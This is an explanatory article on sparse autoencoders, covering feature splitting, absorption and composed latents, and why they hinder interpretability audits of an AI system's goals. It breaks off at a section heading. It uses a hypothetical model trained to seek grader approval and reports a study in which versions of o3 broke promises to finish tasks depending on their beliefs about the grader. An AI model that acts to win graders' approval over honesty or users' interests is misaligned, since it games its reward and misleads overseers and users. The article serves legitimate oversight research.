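# Feature splitting, absorption and composed features as obstacles to reading an AI system's goals

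## Sparse autoencoders and goals made of several concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activity of a larger network, using only a few units at a time from a large set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, use SAEs to turn long vectors of numbers into lists of parts that a person can label, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm or an error in code. Safety is a large part of the motivation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) includes knowledge of a system's goals and plans among the possible benefits of such work. However, the parts on an SAE's list do not always match the concepts that the network uses, and when a goal combines several concepts, a mismatch can occur in several places.

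### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and researchers often train SAEs on that vector.

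Interpreting activations one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers therefore look for concepts in directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers in the activation vector. If **d** is a direction of length one that stands for "starts with S", and **x** is the activation vector for some token, then the dot product **d** · **x** measures roughly how strongly the model represents that the token starts with S. Adding a positive multiple of **d** to **x** should push the model's output toward that concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some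 settings. Days of the week, however, seem to lie on a circle in a plane, which no single direction captures.

A vector with 2,000 entries has room for only 2,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the concepts fit because their directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a single number stores two concepts, one as +1 and the other as −1. This fails only when both concepts are present and cancel out. If each occurs independently on one token in a hundred, that happens on one token in ten thousand. Researchers now disagree about whether large language models store concepts this way, and Barez and colleagues call superposition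 a hypothesis, not an established fact.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector and computes a strength for each unit, and the decoder adds up the units' directions, weighted by those strengths, to rebuild the vector. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with the notation slightly simplified, the two steps are

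$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Here **x** is the activation vector, **x̂** is its reconstruction, *F* is the number of units, and **c** is a constant offset. Unit *i* has an encoder direction **e**ᵢ, a bias *b*ᵢ that sets how easily it switches on, and a decoder direction **d**ᵢ that it contributes to the reconstruction. Its strength on this input is *f*ᵢ(**x**). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit with a bias of −0.5 has strength 1.5 when the dot product of **x** and **e**ᵢ is 2, and strength 0 when the dot product is 0.3.

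Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\;\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert \;\right]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the strength of each active unit. The penalty includes the factor ‖**d**ᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, because without it training could lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, with no gain in sparsity. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. With λ at zero, the SAE can use any number of units on every token, while a high λ forces it to use only a few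 and makes the reconstruction worse.

No term in this loss measures whether the autoencoder's features match the concepts that the model uses. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce this match, because a vector that is the sum of a few concept directions should have its sparsest description in terms of those directions.

This section uses *feature* for a property that the model represents, such as "starts with S" or "approval", and *latent* for one learned unit of an SAE, with its encoder and its decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues call both features. Shi and colleagues prefer "latents" for the units, because the method has to establish that the units are the same as the model's features.

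SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The ReLU/L1 type described above penalizes the total strength of the latents. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when it is below that threshold.

A sparse autoencoder's full set of latents is its *dictionary*, and the number of latents is the dictionary's *width*. *L0* is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 of these latents were active on the average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. About 65 percent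 of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, so width can overstate how many latents are in use. Width also doesn't measure how many features the model has, since many latents may overlap. Researchers choose both width and sparsity, and different choices divide the same model's activations into different parts.

### Labels, precision and recall

A newly trained latent is an unlabeled direction. To label it, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. They often use another language model for this last step. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the twenty texts that activate each latent most strongly, and they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a proposed label fitted the text on which the latent fired, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a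 clean match).

A plausible label is weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which the top examples for random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons. More important for what follows, the procedure starts from text on which the latent fires, so it never examines cases where the latent should fire but doesn't.

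Precision and recall measure the two kinds of error separately. Suppose a text has 100 tokens that start with S, and a latent labeled "starts with S" fires on 80 tokens, 72 of which do start with S. Its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is 72 out of 80, or 90 percent. Its recall, the share of true cases it catches, is 72 out of 100, or 72 percent. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.80. Someone who inspected only the latent's firings would see that 90 percent were correct but would not see the 28 tokens it missed.

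First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is always known. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used them to check several hundred SAEs, most of them from Gemma Scope, an open collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. For each letter, they picked the latent that best matched it. In SAEs with a low L0, these latents tended to have high precision and low recall, while SAEs with a high L0 tended to show the reverse. A sparser SAE can therefore look more accurate to someone who checks only the tokens where a latent fires, even though its latents miss more of the tokens that start with their letter.

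### Probes and ablation

To find what a latent misses, researchers need a second detector for the same concept. They usually use a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that they train on labelled activations. For example, if each token is labelled by whether it starts with S, training finds the direction and cut-off that best separate the two groups. Chanin and colleagues trained their probes on 80 percent of the tokens and tested them on the remaining 20 percent. No SAE in their study had letter latents that matched the probes' F1 score, so the individual latents captured only part of the information in the activations.

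A probe needs labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of, whereas an SAE can find concepts that nobody was looking for. Detecting a concept with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that a broad range of properties can be read linearly even from networks with random, untrained weights.

*Ablation* tests whether a model uses a component by removing it, here by setting a latent's strength to zero, and measuring how the output changes. In the first-letter experiments, the measure was the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. If this difference falls when a latent is set to zero, the model was relying on what that latent contributed. A component can detect a concept even when removing that component barely affects the output. In work by Gurnee and colleagues that Shi and colleagues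 review, ablating one neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion.

### Goals as combinations

Goals are harder to define than first letters. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that there is no established method for attributing goals to language model agents. They argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide, because an agent may fail at its goal for lack of ability, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well when good behaviour serves that goal.

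Here, a goal is an outcome that a trained system represents internally and that steers its actions, including when new circumstances call for new means. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) use a stricter, testable definition, which requires a state that forms before the action begins, can lead to different actions in different settings, and lasts until the action is complete. They found such states in a model writing code, but the goals were short-range, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, and the prompt had spelled them out. Safety researchers worry about goals that training has instilled and no prompt states.

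The running example from here on is a hypothetical model of that sort. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with automated or human graders scoring its work, and it ended up with the goal of getting approval from the graders of its work. This is a *combined goal*, meaning that its content combines several concepts. The combination affects the model's behavior. A model that wanted approval from anybody would flatter its users, but this model would disappoint a user whenever it believed that the grader preferred something else.

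The model is invented, but researchers have measured a similar tendency in real ones. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version's behaviour therefore depended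 heavily on its beliefs about the grader. The study had to set the grader against the developers because a model that follows one acts the same as a model that follows the other whenever the two agree. The evidence is behavioural, and the researchers did not use an SAE to look for the goal inside the model.

To look for the goal with an SAE, an auditor might run the model on tasks where the goal should be at work, record the activations, and pass them through the encoder. This produces a list of active latents with their labels and strengths, perhaps a few hundred for each token. The auditor discards the latents that concern grammar or the subject of the task, uses ablation to find which of the others affect the model's choices, and tries to piece the goal together from those. Suppose the remaining latents are "approval" and "grader".

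Those two labels fit the true goal, but they also fit other possibilities. The model might be trying to win the grader's approval or to avoid it, or it might be registering that the grader wants someone's approval. It might have no goal involving approval and only expect the grader to approve, or be reading a text about exams. Chalmers points out that an order to kill people and an order never to kill them would both activate the concepts "kill" and "humans", and that even a complete proposition could be something the system believes, wants or only supposes. Templeton and colleagues similarly caution, about the deception latents they found in Claude, that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. A list of concepts also doesn't show whether a model treats the grader's approval as an end in itself or pursues it to protect some other objective, a distinction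 drawn by Højmark and colleagues.

A list of active concepts is therefore not enough to identify a goal. The auditor also needs to know how the concepts are related: who approves of whom, whether a negation applies, and whether the whole is an aim or a belief. Reading combined content is hard for other methods too. Sen Sharma and colleagues used no SAE and instead had the model describe its own internal state in words. They tested this method on prompts whose examples followed an unstated rule. When there was one rule, the model described it correctly 36 percent of the time on average. When the prompt combined rules, the model named at least one of them in 21 percent of cases.

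An auditor who works from labelled latents, however, has to identify the parts of a goal before working out how they are related. If no latent on the list stands for graders, the auditor can't include the grader in an account of who approves of whom. The auditor also wouldn't see that anything was missing. "User" would be active in almost any conversation, so without "grader" the natural reading is that the model wants to please its users, which is a different and more reassuring goal.

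A dictionary can fail to supply the right parts in three ways. In *feature splitting*, a larger or sparser dictionary replaces one latent of a smaller dictionary with several narrower ones, so "approval" might be divided among latents for praise, high marks and acceptance. In *feature absorption*, a general latent doesn't fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent carries its direction there, so the "approval" latent might fail to fire just when the approval comes from a grader. A *composed feature* is a latent that represents a combination instead of its parts, so one latent might fire for approval from graders while the dictionary has no separate latent for approval or for graders. Researchers have measured these failures almost entirely on simple properties such as first letters, so applying them to the approval-seeking model is an inference.

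## How dictionaries split one concept and merge several

### From one base64 latent to three

Bricken and colleagues discovered feature splitting when they compared dictionaries of different widths, all trained on the same small language model. Their clearest case was base64, a format that encodes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent dictionary had a single base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. In the 4,096-latent dictionary, the researchers noticed that one base64 latent did not fire on some base64 text, which two other latents covered. The 16,384-latent dictionary had many more base64 latents.

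One of the three latents fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Both raised the probability of much the same next tokens, except that the digit latent raised the probability of another digit far less. The researchers attributed this to tokenization, which joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The third latent seemed to follow no rule until they decoded the strings on which it fired most strongly and found readable text, which the top examples for the other two latents did not contain. Nobody had been looking for this distinction, and it was not visible in the smaller dictionary.

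Latents for the word "the" split in a similar way. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "remainder". The dictionary with 16,384 latents had narrower ones, including one for machine learning that raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra and topology that raised the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

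Bricken and colleagues took this as fairly good news. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which training would find if the dictionary had unlimited width. Many of these features would lie in tight clusters, with similar directions, because they have similar effects on the model's output. A small dictionary doesn't have enough latents for every member of a cluster, so it covers the cluster with one broader latent. Widening the dictionary would then add detail to the summary a narrow one gives, so choosing exactly the right width would matter less. The conjecture also explained some odd latents in the small dictionaries, which fired on every occurrence of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. In larger dictionaries, many latents for "P" in different contexts replaced the single one, each with its own effect on the next token.

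Bricken and colleagues found that latents at one dictionary width both split and merged to form the latents at the next. The merging fits less well with the idea that a wider dictionary only adds detail, because each of its latents should then branch off from a single latent in the narrower dictionary.

### Counting splits

Chanin and colleagues counted splits of first-letter concepts using *k-sparse probes*, linear probes that each use only *k* latents. They first trained a probe on all the latents of an SAE, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights toward zero. They then kept the *k* latents with the largest weights and trained a new probe on those alone, repeating this for every *k* from 1 to 15. If adding a latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split. They chose this threshold by judgement after looking at clear cases, in which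 F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

One clear case was the letter L in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. One latent fired on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". A probe limited to either latent misses the tokens that the other fires on, so F1 rose sharply when the probe could use two latents (*k* = 2) instead of one. For the letter N in the same SAE, F1 stayed roughly level as *k* increased, so the additional latents contributed little.

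The threshold for the increase in F1 determines which latents count as splits. The earlier "starts with S" latent caught 72 of 100 true cases and had an F1 of 0.80. Adding a latent that catches ten of the missing tokens, with no new errors, raises F1 to 0.86, so the test records a split. Adding a latent that fires on a single word, and so catches only one missing token, raises F1 by less than 0.01. The test therefore detects broad divisions, such as upper and lower case, but misses the single-word latents that matter for absorption.

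Splitting also depends on sparsity. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter when L0, the average number of active latents per token, was lower. A researcher who wants a shorter list of active latents should therefore expect those latents to be narrower.

Chanin and colleagues did not think such splits were necessarily a problem. Both L latents are easy to identify, and separating the two cases is useful for some purposes. That view is reasonable for letters, where researchers can use labelled examples to tell which latents belong together. For a concept that nobody has labelled, they can't run the k-sparse test and would have to notice that several narrow latents share a theme.

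A complete split also removes the general concept's own latent from the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for question marks, full stops and commas. Each new latent may be easy to interpret, but the dictionary no longer has one for punctuation in general, even though the model may use that concept in its computation. The punctuation direction remains only as a component of each narrower latent's decoder direction. The comma latent, for instance, adds "punctuation" and "comma" to the reconstruction together. The training loss causes splitting to merge the general concept with each specific one in this way.

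### Why sparsity rewards combinations

The standard illustration uses coloured shapes. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrowed it from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on how neurons might encode objects. A network can have one unit for each pair of colour and shape, or it can have separate units for colours and for shapes and activate one of each. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, applied the same example to SAEs. Suppose that a model represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), and that every input is a single coloured shape. A dictionary can describe these inputs in two ways:

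| | One latent per colour and per shape | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Latents needed | 6 | 9 |
| Latents active on a blue square | 2 | 1 |
| L1 cost of a blue square | 2 | about 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The L1 cost is the sum that the sparsity penalty multiplies by λ. To see where the figures come from, let **u** be the direction for "blue" and **v** the direction for "square". Both have length one, they are at right angles, and both features are present with strength 1, so the activation vector is **u** + **v**. With separate latents, each has strength 1 and the cost is 1 + 1 = 2. A composed latent has a single direction of length one that points halfway between **u** and **v**:

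$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v} = \sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{d}$$

To rebuild the same vector, this latent needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, which is its entire sparsity penalty. The two separate latents correspond to two sides of a square, with a total length of 2, and the composed latent corresponds to the diagonal. Both dictionaries rebuild the vector exactly, so the one with the composed latent has the lower loss.

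The calculation holds even if all nine combinations are equally common, so that an object's colour gives no information about its shape. The L1 penalty for each input is still 2 with separate latents and 1.41 with composed ones. The loss therefore favours merging features even when they are statistically independent and the model may use them independently. TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but the incentive is similar, because a composed latent takes up one of the *k* places instead of two, which leaves room for another latent that can reduce the error.

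Dictionary width and variation in feature strength both limit the merging. Covering 100 colours and 100 shapes takes 200 separate latents but 10,000 composed ones, and few dictionaries would have room for every combination of every pair of properties. Variation in strength makes a composed latent less accurate. If "blue" has strength 1 and "square" has strength 0.5, a latent in the halfway direction leaves a squared error of at best 0.125, while the L1 norm falls from 1.5 to 1.06. Whether this lowers the total loss depends on λ. A wide dictionary can reduce the error by adding latents for the same pair in other proportions.

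A dictionary can also keep latents for the parts and still avoid using them when the parts occur together. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, noted that the encoder needs negative weights for this. Suppose that *r* is the strength of "red" and *s* the strength of "square", and that each is either 0 or 1. Three latents with the following strengths do the job:

$$f_{\text{red}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(r-s), \qquad f_{\text{square}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-r), \qquad f_{\text{red square}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(r+s-1)$$

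Of these three latents, a red circle activates only the "red" one and a blue square only the "square" one. On a red square, *r* and *s* cancel in the first two expressions, so only the third latent fires, and it adds both directions. Someone who labelled the first latent from the inputs that activate it would call it "red", even though it doesn't fire on red squares.

Till's main worry was that combinations might keep rarer features out of the dictionary altogether. An SAE might have only three latents for three features, where the first two often occur together and the third is rare and occurs alone. It could use its third latent for either the rare feature or the combination of the first two. With λ at 0.1, a latent for the combination lowers the loss by about 0.06 each time the pair occurs. Having no latent for the rare feature raises the loss by 0.9 each time it occurs, because the error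 rises by 1 and the penalty falls by 0.1. Representing the combination therefore gives a lower total loss once the pair is more than about fifteen times as common as the rare feature, and the dictionary then doesn't represent the rare feature at all, even as part of another latent.

Relaxing the pressure for sparsity doesn't reliably stop an SAE from mixing features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports experiments with BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents per input (L0) across a batch. The SAEs mixed correlated features when L0 was too low, and learned other solutions that also mixed features when it was too high.

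### Splitting as a form of merging

Till used this argument to reinterpret the base64 and "the" results. Suppose the model has separate features for the word "the", mathematical prose, topology and abstract algebra. A narrow dictionary may have room for the common combination of "the" with mathematical prose. A wider dictionary can also fit rarer combinations, such as "the" with mathematical prose and topology. The latents become more specific as the dictionary grows, as Bricken and colleagues observed, although the model's own features stay the same. The base64 latents fit this reading too, since the digit latent could be a combination of "base64" and "digit".

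If Bricken and colleagues are right, widening a dictionary brings it closer to the model's own features, but on Till's account it can move the dictionary further from them. The narrow latents support different predictions, such as "quotient" after "the" in algebra. These don't show which account is right, because a model with one feature for "the" and another for algebra would make the same predictions by adding the two features' effects.

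A commenter on Till's post argued that an SAE with enough latents could have one for every distinct input. It would reconstruct each input perfectly with a single active latent, but it would lose everything that the inputs have in common. Till mostly agreed, but doubted that a one-layer encoder could keep the latents for neighbouring inputs from firing as well. The argument is a serious difficulty for the conjecture, because it suggests that training approaches a list of inputs as width grows without limit. The commenter still preferred too much splitting to too little, because researchers can trace a computation through split features.

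Till also proposed an experiment that adds a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The penalty should do little harm to the reconstruction if the model's features are nearly at right angles to each other, but a lot if they come in tight clusters. Another commenter quickly tried this on a one-layer model with a dictionary of 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, with L0 almost unchanged at 17 and 18. Such a small drop favours Till's account, but it comes from one informal run, and the commenter did not report whether the new latents were closer to the parts Till had in mind.

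Better evidence of merging comes from Leask and colleagues, who compared eight dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They matched latents across dictionaries by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Some latents in a larger dictionary resembled one latent in a smaller dictionary, as expected from ordinary splitting. Others closely resembled several at once, as expected if the larger dictionary had combined them. In further work on the same model, they broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". These results show that latents in wide dictionaries often have simpler components, but not that GPT-2 itself uses those components, because the smaller dictionary used for comparison was also trained with a sparsity objective.

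### A toy experiment and its critics

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to tell whether an SAE has merged them. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, therefore built a data set with four known features in two groups: *x*₁ and *x*₂, which represent two colours, and *y*₁ and *y*₂, which represent two shapes. Each data point contained exactly one feature from each group, and all four combinations were equally common. The features' strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one version, the two features in a data point always had the same strength, and in another their strengths were independent.

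A small neural network then learned to compress these four numbers into two and rebuild the four from them. With the two hidden numbers plotted as coordinates on a page, *x*₁ and *x*₂ pointed left and right, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ pointed up and down. The researchers trained SAEs on the hidden numbers, with five runs for each choice of settings, and varied the learning rate and the weight of the sparsity penalty each by a factor of 100. An SAE's latents would point along the axes if it recovered the four original features, and along the diagonals if it learned combinations of them.

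The SAEs mostly learned combinations rather than the original features. With equal strengths and the settings that the researchers examined most closely, all five runs learned combinations, and only one also found any original feature. Almost all the SAEs learned the four diagonals cleanly when the strengths were independent, though the researchers had expected independence to make combinations less likely. Till's overlap penalty didn't help either, because it depends only on the angles between directions, and those are the same among the four diagonals as among the four axis directions.

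Readers of the post objected that the SAEs' results were not errors. An SAE in this experiment receives only points on a plane, not the four original numbers, and the same points could have come from a different set of four features. The researchers had chosen to call the axes the "true" features, but the SAE's training data did not reflect that choice. One reader added that the data's own main directions lay on the diagonals. When the strengths are equal, every point lies on a diagonal. When they are independent, the points fill a square, and the points furthest from its centre are the corners, which lie on the diagonals.

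The L1 penalty supports this objection, though more weakly when the strengths are independent. For a point with strengths *a* and *b*, the penalty is *a* + *b* with latents along the axes, and √2 times the larger strength with latents along the diagonals. When the strengths are equal, the diagonals reduce the penalty by 29 percent, as they did for the blue square. When the strengths are independent, the average penalty is 1 along the axes and about 0.94 along the diagonals, a reduction of only 6 percent, but the diagonals are still the better solution to the SAE's training problem.

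The post's lead author accepted the criticism of the equal-strength data. He agreed that the data did not contain the features he had intended, so the SAEs weren't really learning composed features. He also had not realized that the diagonals were special in the independent case. After a month of further attempts, he no longer thought this kind of data was the best way to study the problem. But he maintained that recovering a different set of directions would matter in a language model. In the toy data, the axes can be recovered by simply adding and subtracting the diagonals, but it is much less clear how to recover a feature for "the" from latents for "the" in various contexts.

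The researchers had also run a version that partly answers the objection, in which 75 percent of the data points contained only one feature and the rest contained a pair with independent strengths. Single-feature points lie on the axes, so the original features are visible in the data. More SAEs found them, but some still learned combinations, and no choice of settings was reliably better.

The sparsity penalty alone doesn't seem to account for these remaining failures. If the SAE reconstructs its inputs exactly with four latents, the average L1 penalty in this version is about 0.63 along the axes and 0.77 along the diagonals, so the loss now favours the original features. The penalty is lower along the axes once slightly more than a fifth of the data points contain a single feature. Till, commenting on the results, suspected that training often failed to find the solution with the lowest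 loss, perhaps because such a small SAE easily gets stuck.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in its title. When two features never appear apart, an SAE tends to learn their combination, and it is debatable whether that is a mistake. When they often appear apart, merging them benefits a small dictionary less, though a wider one could hold both the parts and their combinations. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the original features if each group had many members, because any one combination would then be rare. They made an exception for features that almost always occur together.

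Larger tests on artificial data have given mixed results. A reader of the post pointed to an earlier experiment by Sharkey and colleagues, with many more features and dimensions, that recovered the original features in some settings. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test in which SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the known features. That figure doesn't separate merging from other causes of failure.

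### Combinations that belong to the model

A composed latent is a mistake only if the model represents the parts separately, and a model may sometimes have good reason to represent the combination. Olah points out that a network with one unit for each coloured shape can do things that a network with separate units for colours and shapes can't. For example, a later neuron could respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. No weighted sum of separate colour and shape units can do this, because the two wanted combinations together contain exactly the same parts as the two unwanted ones. By the same reasoning, a model might have a single feature for approval from graders, and a latent for that combination would then be correct.

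Probes can't show which kind of representation a model has. In a network with one unit per coloured shape, a linear probe for "red" would work well because it could add up the units for red circles, red squares and red triangles. Olah thinks such a network still has no "red" feature. The same applies to the two L latents in Gemma Scope. The model might have two features for the letter even if a single probe detects both upper-case and lower-case L.

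Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe ways a model could produce combinations without any influence from an SAE. If a network simply adds feature directions together, the sum has no order, so a duck on top of a capybara would have the same representation as a capybara on top of a duck. A network could solve this by transforming the direction of whatever is in the second position before adding it. Each concept would then have two directions, one for each position. A dictionary trained on such a network would probably find both, and so contain twice as many latents as there are concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. A researcher might mistake them for the result of splitting, but the difference between them would encode the concept's role in the relation.

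A network might instead combine features multiplicatively, giving each pair its own direction. With *m* features, a dictionary could then have as many as *m*² directions to find. Wattenberg and Viégas see a possible sign of this in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely. It has no general latent for English prepositions, but has one for prepositions in scientific and statistical writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. Rare pairs would be harder to find. "Inspiring" and "architecture" might each be common enough to have a latent while "inspiring architecture" is not, so the dictionary would miss a direction that the model uses.

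Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, and the preposition latents are equally consistent with Till's explanation, in which the model keeps the parts separate and the SAE merges them. They do suggest a way to look for echo features, which is to check whether a single linear transformation turns many latents into their apparent duplicates. If one did, that would be strong evidence that the model produced the duplicates systematically.

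## How a general latent fails where a specific one fires

Blue and square can each occur without the other, but many pairs of concepts are nested. For example, every dog is an animal, every token "short" starts with S, and approval from a grader is always approval. The general concept in such a pair is the *parent feature*, and the specific one is the *child feature*, which never occurs without its parent. Nested pairs can lead to feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues identified and named. The parent's latent then stays off when the child is present, because the child's latent adds the parent's direction instead.

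### Why absorption makes a code sparser

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features that had perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each. Each input was the sum of the directions of the features present, each with strength 1. The researchers trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million of these inputs. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them exactly, with one latent per feature.

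The researchers then made one of the rarer features a child of the common one. It still occurred on 5 percent of inputs, but now only when the common feature was also present. The SAE recovered the two unrelated features as before. The child's latent still detected the child, but its decoder direction became the sum of the parent's and child's directions. The parent's latent kept the correct decoder direction, but its encoder now subtracted the child's direction, so the latent fired only when the parent occurred without the child.

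Counting active latents shows what the SAE gains:

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents with one per feature | Active latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Average (L0 for the pair) | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both arrangements rebuild every input perfectly, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to prefer the correct one. The sparsity penalty favours absorption.

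After absorption, the parent's latent fires on 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent. Its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 80 percent. The 5 inputs it misses are exactly the ones that also contain the child.

A real parent feature usually has many children. Suppose this one had four, each with its own latent, each present on 5 percent of inputs, and no two present together. The parent's latent would then fire on only 5 percent of inputs, a fifth of the 25 percent it should cover. If the children accounted for every case, the parent's latent would never fire, and the feature would be completely split, as in the punctuation example. Absorption is harder to notice than a complete split because a general latent still exists and seems to work.

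### The proof and its limits

Chanin and colleagues also give a short proof that absorption lowers the loss. Let **u** be the parent's direction and **v** the child's, both of length one and at right angles. The proof considers a family of two-latent SAEs without biases, in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

$$\mathbf{e}_1 = \mathbf{u}-\delta\mathbf{v}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_1=\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{e}_2=\mathbf{v}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_2=\mathbf{v}+\delta\mathbf{u}$$

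Latent 1 belongs to the parent and latent 2 to the child. At δ = 0 each latent matches its own feature, and at δ = 1 absorption is complete. When only the parent is present, the activation vector is **u**. Latent 1 then has strength 1 and latent 2 has strength 0, which rebuilds **u** exactly. When both are present, the vector is **u** + **v**, latent 1 has strength 1 − δ and latent 2 has strength 1. The reconstruction is

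$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{u} + (\mathbf{v}+\delta\mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}.$$

This is exact for every δ, because latent 2 adds precisely what latent 1 leaves out. The sum of the strengths does depend on δ. Averaged over all inputs, it is

$$P_{\text{parent only}} + P_{\text{both}}\,(2-\delta),$$

which falls as δ rises. With the frequencies from the toy model, it drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

The penalty in the proof depends only on the latents' strengths, not on the length of their decoder directions. The child's decoder direction has length √(1+δ²), so it grows as absorption increases. The loss used by Templeton and colleagues includes this length, but absorption still lowers the penalty. On an input with both features, the penalty becomes (1 − δ) + √(1+δ²), which falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1. The average penalty in the toy model then drops from 0.30 to about 0.27.

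Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this one family of SAEs, so it doesn't establish that the best possible SAE absorbs. They also note that the two directions are at right angles. Absorption therefore doesn't require superposition and could occur even in a model that stored every concept in its own separate direction.

Absorption doesn't require a penalty on activation strength either. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE, limited to an average of two active latents per input, on twelve features. The parent was present on 40 percent of inputs, the child accompanied it 60 percent of the time, and each of the other ten features was present on 15 percent of inputs. The SAE showed the same pattern of absorption. An average input contains 2.14 features, slightly more than the limit, and absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90. The experiment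 shows that a tight limit can cause absorption, but it doesn't test a looser one.

### Features that vary or only sometimes coincide

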